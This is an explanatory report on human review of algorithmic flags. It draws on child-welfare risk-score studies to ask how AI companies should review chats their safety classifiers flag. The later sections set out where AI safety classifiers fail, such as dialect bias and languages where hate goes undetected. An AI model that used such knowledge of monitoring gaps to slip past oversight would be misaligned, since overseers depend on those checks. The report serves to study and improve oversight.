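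Allegheny staff see reports with low scores and can investigate them anyway. Reviewers of AI conversations cannot overrule a low score in this way, because they read a conversation only if the classifier flags it or someone complains about the user. The company defers completely to the classifier on all other conversations, however independently reviewers judge the ones they read.

OpenAI's account of its review process does not reveal how often reviewers dismiss flags. The child welfare studies suggest some ways to make reviewers' judgment more independent. A company could ask reviewers to read a conversation and record a first verdict before showing them the score, the category and any explanation. Reviewers would still know that the conversation had been flagged, so the company could also mix in some that had not. With one unflagged conversation for every ten flagged ones, reviewers would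 have 10% more to read and could still assume that 91% of the queue had been flagged. An even mix would double their work, and they would read many more private conversations that the software had not flagged.

Hiding the machine's reasons also has a drawback, because the one alarming message in a three-week conversation may be hard to find unless the software highlights it. A company could use the slower method on a sample of cases and compare the verdicts with those of reviewers who saw everything at once.

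When a reviewer's first verdict contradicts a very high score, a second person could look at the case, much as an Allegheny supervisor does. But if only disagreement requires a written explanation, reviewers will learn that agreeing is less work. A company could avoid this by asking for a sentence of explanation either way.

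## Does human review correct the machine's errors?

Child welfare staff correct some of the machine's errors. They did not follow many of the wrong scores they saw during a software fault in Allegheny County, and in a randomized trial in Larimer County, children seem to have come to less harm when staff could consult a risk score. But these staff also considered reports with low scores and had information the model lacked. Reviewers of AI conversations often have neither advantage.

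### The Allegheny County glitch

For its first two and a half years, the AFST calculated some scores from the wrong data. A database query that should have counted something in a family's history could return zero instead, and the screener saw a score based on that zero. The problem lasted until February 2019, according to Cheng and Chouldechova. Screeners did not know about it, but they could open the original records, which were correct.

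Deliberately showing screeners false scores about real children would be unethical, so the accident gave researchers a rare opportunity. Fogliato and colleagues compared the score each screener saw with the score the model would have produced from the right data. If screeners had simply followed the displayed score, two reports showing a 12 would have been equally likely to lead to an investigation, even if one of them should have shown an 18.

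The researchers' first analysis, published in 2020, covered 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. After the investigations, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others for services. Investigators never see the score, so their findings are fairly independent evidence that the screeners were right to be concerned.

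Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports the software marked as mandatory screen-ins, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

A longer paper by Fogliato and colleagues, from 2022, counts how often the mandatory flag was wrong:

| | Software showed a flag | Software showed no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 reports | 1,958 reports |
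| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 reports | 8,056 reports |

More than two thirds of the reports that should have had a flag did not get one. Staff still investigated these reports about as often as the correctly flagged ones. Most of these reports displayed fairly high scores, which gave staff some warning.

The longer paper also controls for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Among reports with the same correct score, those shown with too low a score had about 1.7 times the odds of an investigation. A low score can hardly have made screeners more worried, so these families probably differed in other ways. The glitch was not random, since the researchers could partly predict from a case's characteristics whether its score would be wrong. That makes sense, because replacing a count with zero changes nothing for a family with no history. The comparison is good evidence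 that screeners did not follow the displayed score blindly, but we cannot use it to measure how much of each error they corrected.

The evidence on false flags is less reassuring. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the 41 reports with a mistaken flag as for similar reports without one, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Staff may have discounted these flags somewhat but still given them too much weight. Because there were only 41 such reports, the researchers treat this as only a hint of automation bias.

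The glitch was also a relatively easy test for screeners. A correct score here means only the one the model would have given with the right data, so a screener could make up for the fault by reading the records that the software had failed to count. That does not show that screeners can recognize a properly calculated score that is wrong about a child, such as a low score for a family whose problems have never reached any agency.

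Fogliato and colleagues suggested in 2020 that having learned to make decisions without a score may have helped the screeners make up for the glitch. Cheng and Chouldechova later checked and found no evidence that experienced screeners did so better than newer ones. Access to the right records seems a more likely explanation.

The 2022 paper also compares staff decisions with a simulated rule that selects the reports with the highest displayed scores, keeping the total number of investigations the same. Staff with the tool investigated 62% of reports involving a Black child and 53% of other reports, the same nine-point gap as before the tool. Under the simulated rule, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. Staff also investigated 58% of reports from poorer neighborhoods and 57% of others, compared with 65% and 54% under the rule.

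Staff achieved this while responding to the score in much the same way for Black children as for others, but they also considered other facts. The simulation used the faulty scores, so a correctly working model might have produced different gaps.

### Did children come to less harm?

A screener can agree with the correct score and still be wrong about the child, so Grimon and Mills looked at what happened to children after the decision. Their trial in Larimer County covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The software randomly assigned each household to have its scores visible or hidden, and kept it in the same group if someone reported the family again. Teams opened the tool for both groups but saw no score for control households. When a score was available, teams consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

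The researchers then matched the children with statewide hospital records. They counted visits starting 30 days after the first report, so that medical care arranged by the agency would not be counted as harm. They combined six kinds of hospital visit into a "harm index" by measuring each in standard deviations and taking the average.

The table gives a p-value for each result, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if access to the score had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

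| Outcome | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
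| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, which is encouraging, but none of the six results is conclusive alone. The published figures are consistent with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise in injury admissions. The index combining the six is only just statistically significant, and Grimon and Mills specified its parts before the trial but not the index itself. When they instead counted each relevant hospital visit once, they found a 13% fall with a p-value of 0.100.

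The share of children with extremely high harm, the worst 1% of the whole sample, fell by 60% (p = 0.004). This result is more striking, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance either.

For 11% of the children assigned to have a visible score, staff tried to open it but could not because the tool was temporarily unavailable. These children had outcomes similar to those in the control group, which makes it more believable that the score itself made the difference.

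The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. Earlier versions reported a 29% fall in injuries rather than 21%. An early draft also reported the odd finding that teams with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. This finding disappeared when Grimon and Mills excluded 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that never used the tool. A score can't influence a team that doesn't look at it, so the exclusion is reasonable as long as reports went to that group regardless of whether their scores were visible. Still, Grimon and Mills made the exclusion after they had reported results from the larger sample.

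### How the teams used the score

Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. If the score helped, it did so by changing which families the teams chose for other reasons.

There is some direct evidence of this. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11% when the team had one. The investigators did not normally know the score, so a high score would not have made them look harder. Children whose reports the teams closed also had less harm afterward when the teams had the score, but that result is less certain (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance).

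Nearly all of the benefit came from difficult cases, the roughly half of reports in which the team's notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". Harm fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation for the children in these reports and did not change for the rest. Teams also wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family when they had the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of it.

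This kind of influence would be easy to miss in the Douglas County transcripts, where teams almost never changed a decision because of a score. A score can lead someone to ask about the older brother even if no one mentions the score again.

The results on equity are promising but imprecise. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but with it, the rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, however, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. Among all Black children in the trial, the investigation rate fell by 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

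Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, gender and income also narrowed by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills later traced it to an error in how their statistical software handled the variables.

### Would the score alone have done as well?

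The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. It had no group in which the score alone decided, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others whatever the score. Grimon and Mills simulated that group instead. They took the control group and supposed that the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They then had to work out how much harm each child would have suffered:

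| | Score rule would investigate | Score rule would close |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Harm actually recorded | Harm actually recorded, assuming the investigation had made no difference |
| **Team closed the report** | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit from investigating | Harm actually recorded |

Both assumptions in the simulation favor the score rule. If the team investigated a child and the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been just as safe without a visit. If the rule would have investigated a child whose report the team closed, they assumed that the child would have benefited. Nobody knows how much, so they tried a range of values.

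Under these assumptions, the score rule can never do worse than the teams without a score. Even so, the teams with the score did slightly better than the rule unless the assumed benefit of an investigation was very large. The difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the teams' improvement over the control group was only barely significant.

Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the tool would outperform automation. The harm figures give some support to this conclusion but don't establish it. The simulation is a best case for the score rule, which would probably do worse in practice, but the teams' advantage could be due to chance.

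Among children who scored 20 and whose reports the team closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score, but only about 0.1 above average when they had it (p = 0.070 for the difference). This matters to an agency deciding whether to add a mandatory threshold, because forcing an investigation of every child scoring 20 would have helped most when staff could not see the scores. Once they could, they already seemed to be finding many of the children in danger.

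The simulated rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

### Evidence from other evaluations

In the Northampton County trial, supervisors with access to the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care. Baron and colleagues also found that access to the score reduced later reports of maltreatment, and they found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The drop in reports could mean that children were safer, but it could also be partly due to the placements, because neighbors are less likely to report concerns about a child who is no longer at home. In Larimer County, where the hospital results improved, the number of later reports did not change significantly.

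Evaluations of the Allegheny tool are harder to interpret because the county never randomized its use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, compared trends before and after the launch and found that the tool and the policies around it may have slightly reduced accuracy on one measure. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that this method is less robust than a randomized trial.

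Rittenhouse and colleagues studied the same tool in a paper that first appeared in 2023. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the study found the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations, opened cases and removals. Grimon and Mills describe the results of both Allegheny studies as less clear on children's wellbeing. Neither study separates the effect of staff's judgment from that of the score and its defaults, so they provide little evidence on whether review corrected errors.

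### When overrides make decisions worse

Outside child welfare, people have often done harm by overruling an algorithm. Kentucky gave its judges a risk score for people awaiting trial and recommended release without money bail for those at low or moderate risk. Cheng and Chouldechova recount Alex Albright's finding that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities grew, even though the policy recommended the same treatment for both groups.

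Cheng and Chouldechova also describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which online workers predicted how defendants would behave before trial. Workers who saw a risk assessment made less accurate predictions than the assessment itself, and they could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the tool's. Like other experiments on online workers, this one is weaker evidence about professionals.

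The closest parallel to the Allegheny glitch comes from Maryland, where Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied criminal cases in which the sentence recommended by state guidelines had been miscalculated. According to a summary by Fogliato and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offenses they became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low. Allegheny's screeners did nearly the opposite: they caught scores that were too low and may have deferred to flags that were too high. Perhaps people notice the errors they fear most, and child welfare staff have good reason to fear missing an abused child.

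Whether an override counts as a mistake also depends on the outcome used to judge it. Haim and Vaithianathan found that following the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did in the western county they studied. That counts in the score's favor, but the developers built it to predict removals. The staff had to decide whether a new allegation met the legal standard for an investigation, and the model did not use the allegation. In Larimer County, high-scoring children whose reports the team closed often turned out to be fairly safe, so many of those overrides were probably right.

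These findings don't support a general rule for or against giving a person the final decision. Human review had better results in child welfare than in bail, and several features of the work could explain why.

### What made review useful

The most convincing explanation is that staff had information the model lacked, such as the current allegation in Larimer County and the correct records behind a faulty score in Allegheny County. Grimon and Mills think the Larimer tool's narrow set of data may even have helped, because staff knew exactly what it left out. They cite a research review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which suggests that people and algorithms work best together when the people are better at part of the task and know which part.

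A chat reviewer who sees only the text the classifier scored lacks this advantage. If the classifier flags a thriller plot as a real plan and the text also convinces the reviewer, the review will not correct the error. A reviewer may still catch a song lyric or local joke that was wrongly flagged because it was taken literally, though this will happen less often as models get better at recognizing lyrics and jokes.

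Review could also catch technical faults like Allegheny's. Suppose a company's software passes only the last ten messages of each conversation to the classifier, which flags a user who explained in her first message that she was writing a screenplay. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation can dismiss the flag, but one who sees only those ten messages will probably make the same mistake as the classifier.

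A summary written by the software carries a similar risk. The AFST showed screeners only a number, not the data behind it. Fogliato and colleagues point out that screeners who saw the data might have spotted the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the data and stopped opening the original records. A company that gives reviewers a summary should make the full conversation just as easy to open.

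Time probably matters too. Allegheny screeners spent about half an hour on each call and its paperwork. In Larimer County, the score's benefit was concentrated in the quarter of cases that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. Those were presumably the hardest cases, so the result does not prove that longer discussion improves decisions. But earlier research reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues found that people under time pressure rely too much on automated advice.

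A small team with a long queue of flagged chats cannot spend half an hour on each, and it doesn't need to, because many false alarms are obvious. The Larimer results suggest reserving half-hour reviews for cases where the first reviewer is unsure. That only works if reviewers can mark a case as uncertain without hurting their productivity figures.

The evidence for group discussion is weaker. Grimon and Mills think that talking through the score helped the Larimer teams, but they could not compare teams with individuals, and the number of people in a meeting was not random. Larger teams may have reduced some disparities more, but they could not detect a greater reduction in harm. In Allegheny County, a screener and a supervisor caught many wrong scores without a team meeting.

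The value of having a group review chats would depend on what each person adds. Five people with the same training may just agree with one another, while a psychologist or someone who speaks the user's first language could notice things the others would miss. About a dozen people reportedly discussed the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account, so involving many people doesn't guarantee the right decision.

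Reviewers also need real power to overrule the software. Larimer teams could investigate or close a report whatever its score, within the law. In Allegheny County, the clearest hint of automation bias in the glitch data came from reports that screeners could not close without a supervisor's approval. A rule that makes it harder to overrule the software in one direction will tend to leave errors in that direction uncorrected.

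A chat reviewer should be able to dismiss a false alarm before anyone calls the police, because nobody can fully undo a police visit. The reviewer also needs a way to press for a police referral when colleagues are inclined to do nothing. Laws can remove the discretion to dismiss false alarms. Tennessee requires schools to report every threat of mass violence immediately, so staff have no chance to correct a false alarm about a joke.

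Fogliato and colleagues note that experiments have had mixed results when they asked people for their own verdict before showing them the machine's. So a company that adopts this safeguard should check that it reduces errors among its own reviewers.

### What review cannot recover

If people review only flagged cases, they can remove false alarms, but even ideal reviewers cannot find the real cases that the software missed.

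If Allegheny's staff had seen only the reports that carried a mandatory flag, as chat reviewers do, they would have read 932 reports during the glitch and could have thrown out the 41 false flags. They would never have seen the 1,958 reports whose flags were missing. In reality, staff read those reports too and investigated about three quarters of them. They were better at correcting missing flags than false ones.

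The same point follows from the arithmetic. Let s be the classifier's sensitivity, and let r be the share of flagged real cases that reviewers escalate. The sensitivity of the whole process is then:

combined sensitivity = s × r

Since r cannot be more than 1, the combined sensitivity cannot be higher than the classifier's own. Perfect reviewers would leave it unchanged, and every real case they wrongly dismiss lowers it. If staff also read unflagged cases and catch a share u of the real ones among them, the formula becomes:

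combined sensitivity = s × r + (1 − s) × u

The extra term is what Allegheny's screeners added by investigating reports whose scores were too low. For a chat company that reviews only flagged conversations, u is zero. The company can raise it a little by taking complaints from the public and by reading a sample of unflagged conversations. The sample would also help it estimate how much it misses.

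A company can also lower its threshold so that reviewers see more cases. In the made-up table of 1,000 child welfare reports, if the threshold dropped from 18 to 11, reviewers would see 45 of the 50 real cases instead of 30, but they would have more than three times as much to read. If they recognized 80% of the real cases in the shorter queue, they would find 24, and if they stayed as careful with the longer queue, they would find 36. But if the extra work made them miss almost half of the real cases in the longer queue, they would find fewer than 24.

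## Does the combined system burden some groups more than others?

In Allegheny County, the agency investigates a larger share of reports about Black children than about white children. The gap would have been much wider if the agency had relied on the risk score alone, and it is no wider than before the county had a score. Much less is known about AI conversations. In tests, openly available safety models work far worse in some languages than in others, and human review can correct only part of the difference.

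People who argue about these tools often confuse three questions: whether the model alone would produce a disparity, whether reviewers shrink or widen it, and whether final decisions are fairer than they were before the tool. The model alone could produce a disparity even if the agency's final decisions became fairer after adopting it.

Some striking figures can't be used to answer any of these questions. Ho and Burke report that when social workers in Lancaster, California, began using a risk tool, Black children were the subject of nearly half of the investigations it flagged for extra scrutiny, though they made up 22% of the city's children. The tool scored only families already under investigation, so this figure doesn't show how much of the imbalance came from the tool. In Allegheny County, 13.5% of residents are Black, but about half of all reports involve a Black child, an imbalance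 that exists before any software calculates a score.

### The score alone and the staff's decisions

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's screeners with decisions based on the score alone. Using discretionary reports from August 2016 to May 2018, the study simulated investigating every report that scored 15 or higher, the range the software labeled "high risk", and closing the rest.

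In April 2022, just before the paper appeared, the county told the researchers that they had been using the wrong files. It sent new ones, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran every calculation. These are the corrected results:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
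|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The original paper had put the last two gaps at 9 and 20 points, so its main conclusion still held, but its finding on accuracy did not. The rule was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is better. "Accuracy" here means agreement with later removals and new reports, and an investigation can affect both.

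The county called the research "hypothetical" and said that staff can always override the tool. On its web page, the county also says that Ho and Burke's article about the research contained several inaccuracies, and links to a response in which the researchers also correct the article. The county is right that no family faced the simulated rule, but the simulation still helps show what staff contribute and what an agency would lose if budget cuts led it to decide by score alone.

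In the corrected data, the simulated rule would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children, whereas staff investigated about 47%, so the two are not quite comparable. A stricter rule that investigated only the "mandatory" category would have covered 27% of these children, and the gap would still have been 11.7 points (32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children). This suggests that the difference in overall investigation rates doesn't explain the result. The glitch study's simulation, which held the number of investigations constant, supports the same conclusion.

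### How staff narrowed the gap

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Most of them said the tool scored families with many county records too high and those with few too low. One screener pointed out that a family with private insurance can see a private therapist, and those visits don't appear in the county's data. The county has answered that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, and version 2 stopped using benefit records. But a supervisor noted that other records more common among poor families could still raise the score.

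The researchers saw staff act on this view. One report scored 20, and the family had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and a home investigation would achieve little. Another report scored only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy report and dental problems.

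Staff disagreed about whether to consider race. One supervisor said, "I have no idea what races people are." Five screeners said they did consider it, because they thought callers were quicker to report Black families. One gave the example of a white teenager who needed nine root canals. His dentist had spent years trying to get him to come in without ever reporting the family.

These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a later version of the tool. The researchers had also shown the disparity figures to staff before asking how they kept decisions fair.

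The published counts suggest a simpler explanation. They come from the original data and give the share of children whom staff investigated, depending on what the rule would have done:

| The simulated rule would have | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 69% | 65% |
| Closed the report | 45% | 40% |

Staff did not go easier on Black families in either row. The gap narrowed because staff disagreed with the rule so often. More Black children than white children had high scores, so when staff closed about a third of the high-scoring reports, they spared more Black families an investigation. (The table can't prove that staff were biased against Black families either, because the allegations may have differed.)

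A narrower gap does not prove that staff used good judgment, because tossing a coin for every report would have removed the gap entirely. In the glitch study, investigators who had not seen the scores often confirmed the screeners' concerns, which is better evidence of good judgment.

### Before and after the tool

To find out whether the tool made decisions fairer, Rittenhouse and colleagues studied nearly 80,000 discretionary reports made between 2010 and September 2019. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much the investigation rate changed for each group:

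effect on the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Anything that changed both rates equally, such as a general staff shortage, cancels out. The method assumes the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The researchers found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

| Gap between reports with Black and white children | Before the tool | Change after it |
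|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, with the same score and similar circumstances | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Investigated, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Child removed within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

The estimate for removals is the least certain, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. Its control group consists of reports that the county must investigate, because the score cannot affect whether staff investigate them.

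The largest change was among reports with the highest scores, where the software usually defaults to an investigation. Before the tool, staff were more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same score, and the default reduced that difference. But the score also places more Black children in the high-risk group, which tends to widen the overall gap. In Allegheny County, the default's equalizing effect seems to have been at least as large as this widening effect. A score that would be more unequal than staff if used alone can therefore still make staff decisions more equal. In Larimer County, which had no default, Grimon and Mills found that the gap narrowed among low-scoring children instead.

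The improvement may not have lasted. The overall gap narrowed sharply in the year the tool arrived, then partly widened again. It stayed narrower only among high-risk reports. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show the gap narrowing by just 0.7 points, but they cover a shorter period, count children rather than reports and do not adjust for other changes. The studies suggest that the gap narrowed somewhat or stayed about the same.

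A narrower gap can also leave Black families no better off. In the corrected figures, the share of Black children investigated hardly changed. Logan Stapleton told Ho and Burke, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families." Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool mainly added high-risk white children to the investigations. If those children were in danger, investigating them was a good change, but it didn't reduce visits to Black homes.

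The quality of decisions seems to have improved for both groups. Here are the shares of all discretionary reports that ended in each kind of apparent mistake:

| Apparent mistake | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child was removed within six months | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Investigated, but nothing was confirmed | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

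Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Unconfirmed investigations fell by 18% for both groups but became more common among mandatory reports. That increase makes it less likely that a general improvement in the agency's work explains the declines.

Two of the paper's three authors, who built the tool, still work with the county and have an interest in a data consulting company. So an independent replication would be useful, and the county lets other researchers request the data. An earlier outside evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, also found a smaller racial gap in investigations, but possibly a larger one in accuracy.

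Screening is also only one of the stages where disparities can arise. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study that found Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that disparity, so most of it would remain even if screening were perfectly fair.

### What the ACLU audit tested

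The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited the tool's design. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats technical choices as policy decisions because they affect which families the agency investigates.

One such choice is to show the screener only the highest score in the household. The ACLU of Florida explains that the auditors could not get the actual scores by race, so they modeled them from county data for 2010 to 2014. They found that showing only the highest score would have labeled roughly 33% of Black households "high risk" and could make Black families appear to need more scrutiny than other ways of presenting the scores would.

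The combined system could burden some groups more because of family size. Suppose each child has a 15% chance of scoring 18 or higher, independently of any siblings. In a household with n children, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 15% for one child, 28% for two and 39% for three. Siblings share many of the same records, so the real increase is smaller, but larger families would still reach the threshold more often. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, reports involving Black children tend to involve more children. The threshold can therefore affect Black families more, even if the rule doesn't mention race.

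The auditors' other main concern was disability. The model uses public mental health records, so a parent who gets county help for a condition such as ADHD may score higher. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* argues that such records put families under "permanent suspicion" and give them no way to clear themselves. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, also lists "risk by association" and the lack of any way to amend past data among the audit's criticisms.

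The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) concludes that Allegheny County's tool could discriminate against disabled parents. The US Justice Department looked into the same issue, according to the Associated Press's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). HRDAG's conclusion does not show that staff investigated disabled parents needlessly, since a screener may discount an old diagnosis. HRDAG's summary also lists race as an input, which contradicts the developers' account of the model.

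The county's current page gives its general defense, that the tool should "support, not replace, professional judgment". There is some evidence that judgment helps with old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of Cheng and colleagues' study, quotes a screener who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". But screeners can only discount a record after noticing that it raised the score, and the screen doesn't show which records did. None of these studies measured whether staff reduced a disparity related to disability.

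The county also commissioned an ethics review before launch, which approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. That argument is now weaker for the first version, because Stapleton and colleagues' rerun left it unclear whether that version was more accurate than staff.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether a system is fair, because several reasonable measures of fairness usually can't all be equal at once. The conflict comes from base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate, which is one minus the sensitivity. The false positive rate (FPR) is then:

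FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

To see why, take N people. The system catches N × p × (1 − FNR) real cases. Each caught case comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false flags. Dividing the total number of false flags by the N × (1 − p) harmless people gives the formula.

Suppose the system has a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the harm is twice as common in group B:

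| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Real cases | 100 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged | 70 | 140 |
| Harmless people flagged | 70 | 140 |
| All harmless people | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 7.8% | 17.5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be real cases in both groups, and the system misses the same share of real cases in each. But a harmless person in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group A.

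The agency could bring group B's false positive rate down to 7.8%, but only by changing the precision or the miss rate for that group. If it kept precision at 50%, it would miss 69% of the real cases in group B. If it kept the miss rate at 30%, precision in group B would have to rise to 69%, making flags in group A less reliable than flags in group B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes.

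Human review cannot remove this conflict, because the formula applies to any set of yes-or-no decisions, including the final ones, but it can make the conflict less harmful. If review raised precision from 50% to 90% without missing more cases, the false positive rates would fall to 0.9% and 1.9%. Group B's rate would still be about double, but the difference would shrink from nearly 10 percentage points to about one.

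The base rates in the formula are also uncertain. If doctors are quicker to report Black families, or agencies to remove Black children, the recorded base rate will be too high for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to suspect abuse when the child was Black and to miss it when the child was white. They also cite research attributing much of the racial gap in maltreatment to poverty. If the records are biased, a system could have equal measured precision for both groups and still be unfair.

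The Allegheny studies used different measures for this reason. Cheng and colleagues mainly compared investigation rates, and they acknowledge that unequal rates can be justified if one group's children face more danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the gap between children with the same potential for future maltreatment, using later foster care placement as a proxy. By that measure, the gap fell from about 9–10 percentage points to 6–7, so some unjustified disparity probably remained.

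### How classifiers handle different languages

AI companies' classifiers judge what people write, so differences in language matter more than differences in county records. Automated moderation can mistake a dialect for abuse. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the training data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect.

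Newer models still have trouble with dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream white English. Reward models don't flag users, so this is only indirect evidence about safety review.

A company could easily miss this kind of bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models produced positive statements about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect implied it. A company that tests its system by adding "I am Black" to messages could therefore find no problem, while users who write in the dialect get more false flags.

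The most detailed recent test covers languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on test cases in eleven languages. Some cases were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a message quoting an insult in order to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table gives results for two of the stronger systems in four of the languages:

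| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems flagged less of everything in Hindi, including hate aimed at the people reading it, so false flags alone would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group. With PolyGuard, Arabic speakers faced high rates of both false flags and missed hate. It flagged more of the harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

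A larger model did not close the gap. In nine of the languages, moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard model to the 8B version raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance. Native speakers could classify the Arabic and Hindi cases fairly well, so the cases were not impossible to classify.

These results may not carry over to OpenAI or Anthropic. The test cases were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so false flags would be much rarer in ordinary chats. They covered hate speech, whereas a police referral depends on a credible threat. The strongest systems tested were built to judge requests to a chatbot, and they are probably much weaker than the models that leading companies use. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells detection systems, though they did not test its products. Still,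 the results are a good reason to ask companies for error rates in each language, since a classifier can have a strong average and barely work in one language.

Similar mistakes could affect people with particular beliefs or illnesses. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may describe unwanted, frightening thoughts about hurting a baby in words that resemble a threat. A student of religion may ask about a violent passage of scripture. Results broken down by language cannot show how often classifiers flag these users.

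### What reviewers would need

A reviewer who speaks the user's language or dialect has information that a weak classifier lacks. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to such reviewers before the company takes any action. The reviewers would need the original text, since a translation can make an idiom look like a threat.

Even fluent reviewers can struggle with hard cases. In the French test set, native speakers had labeled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. Sap and colleagues later found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Reviewers with those beliefs would add to the classifier's mistakes.

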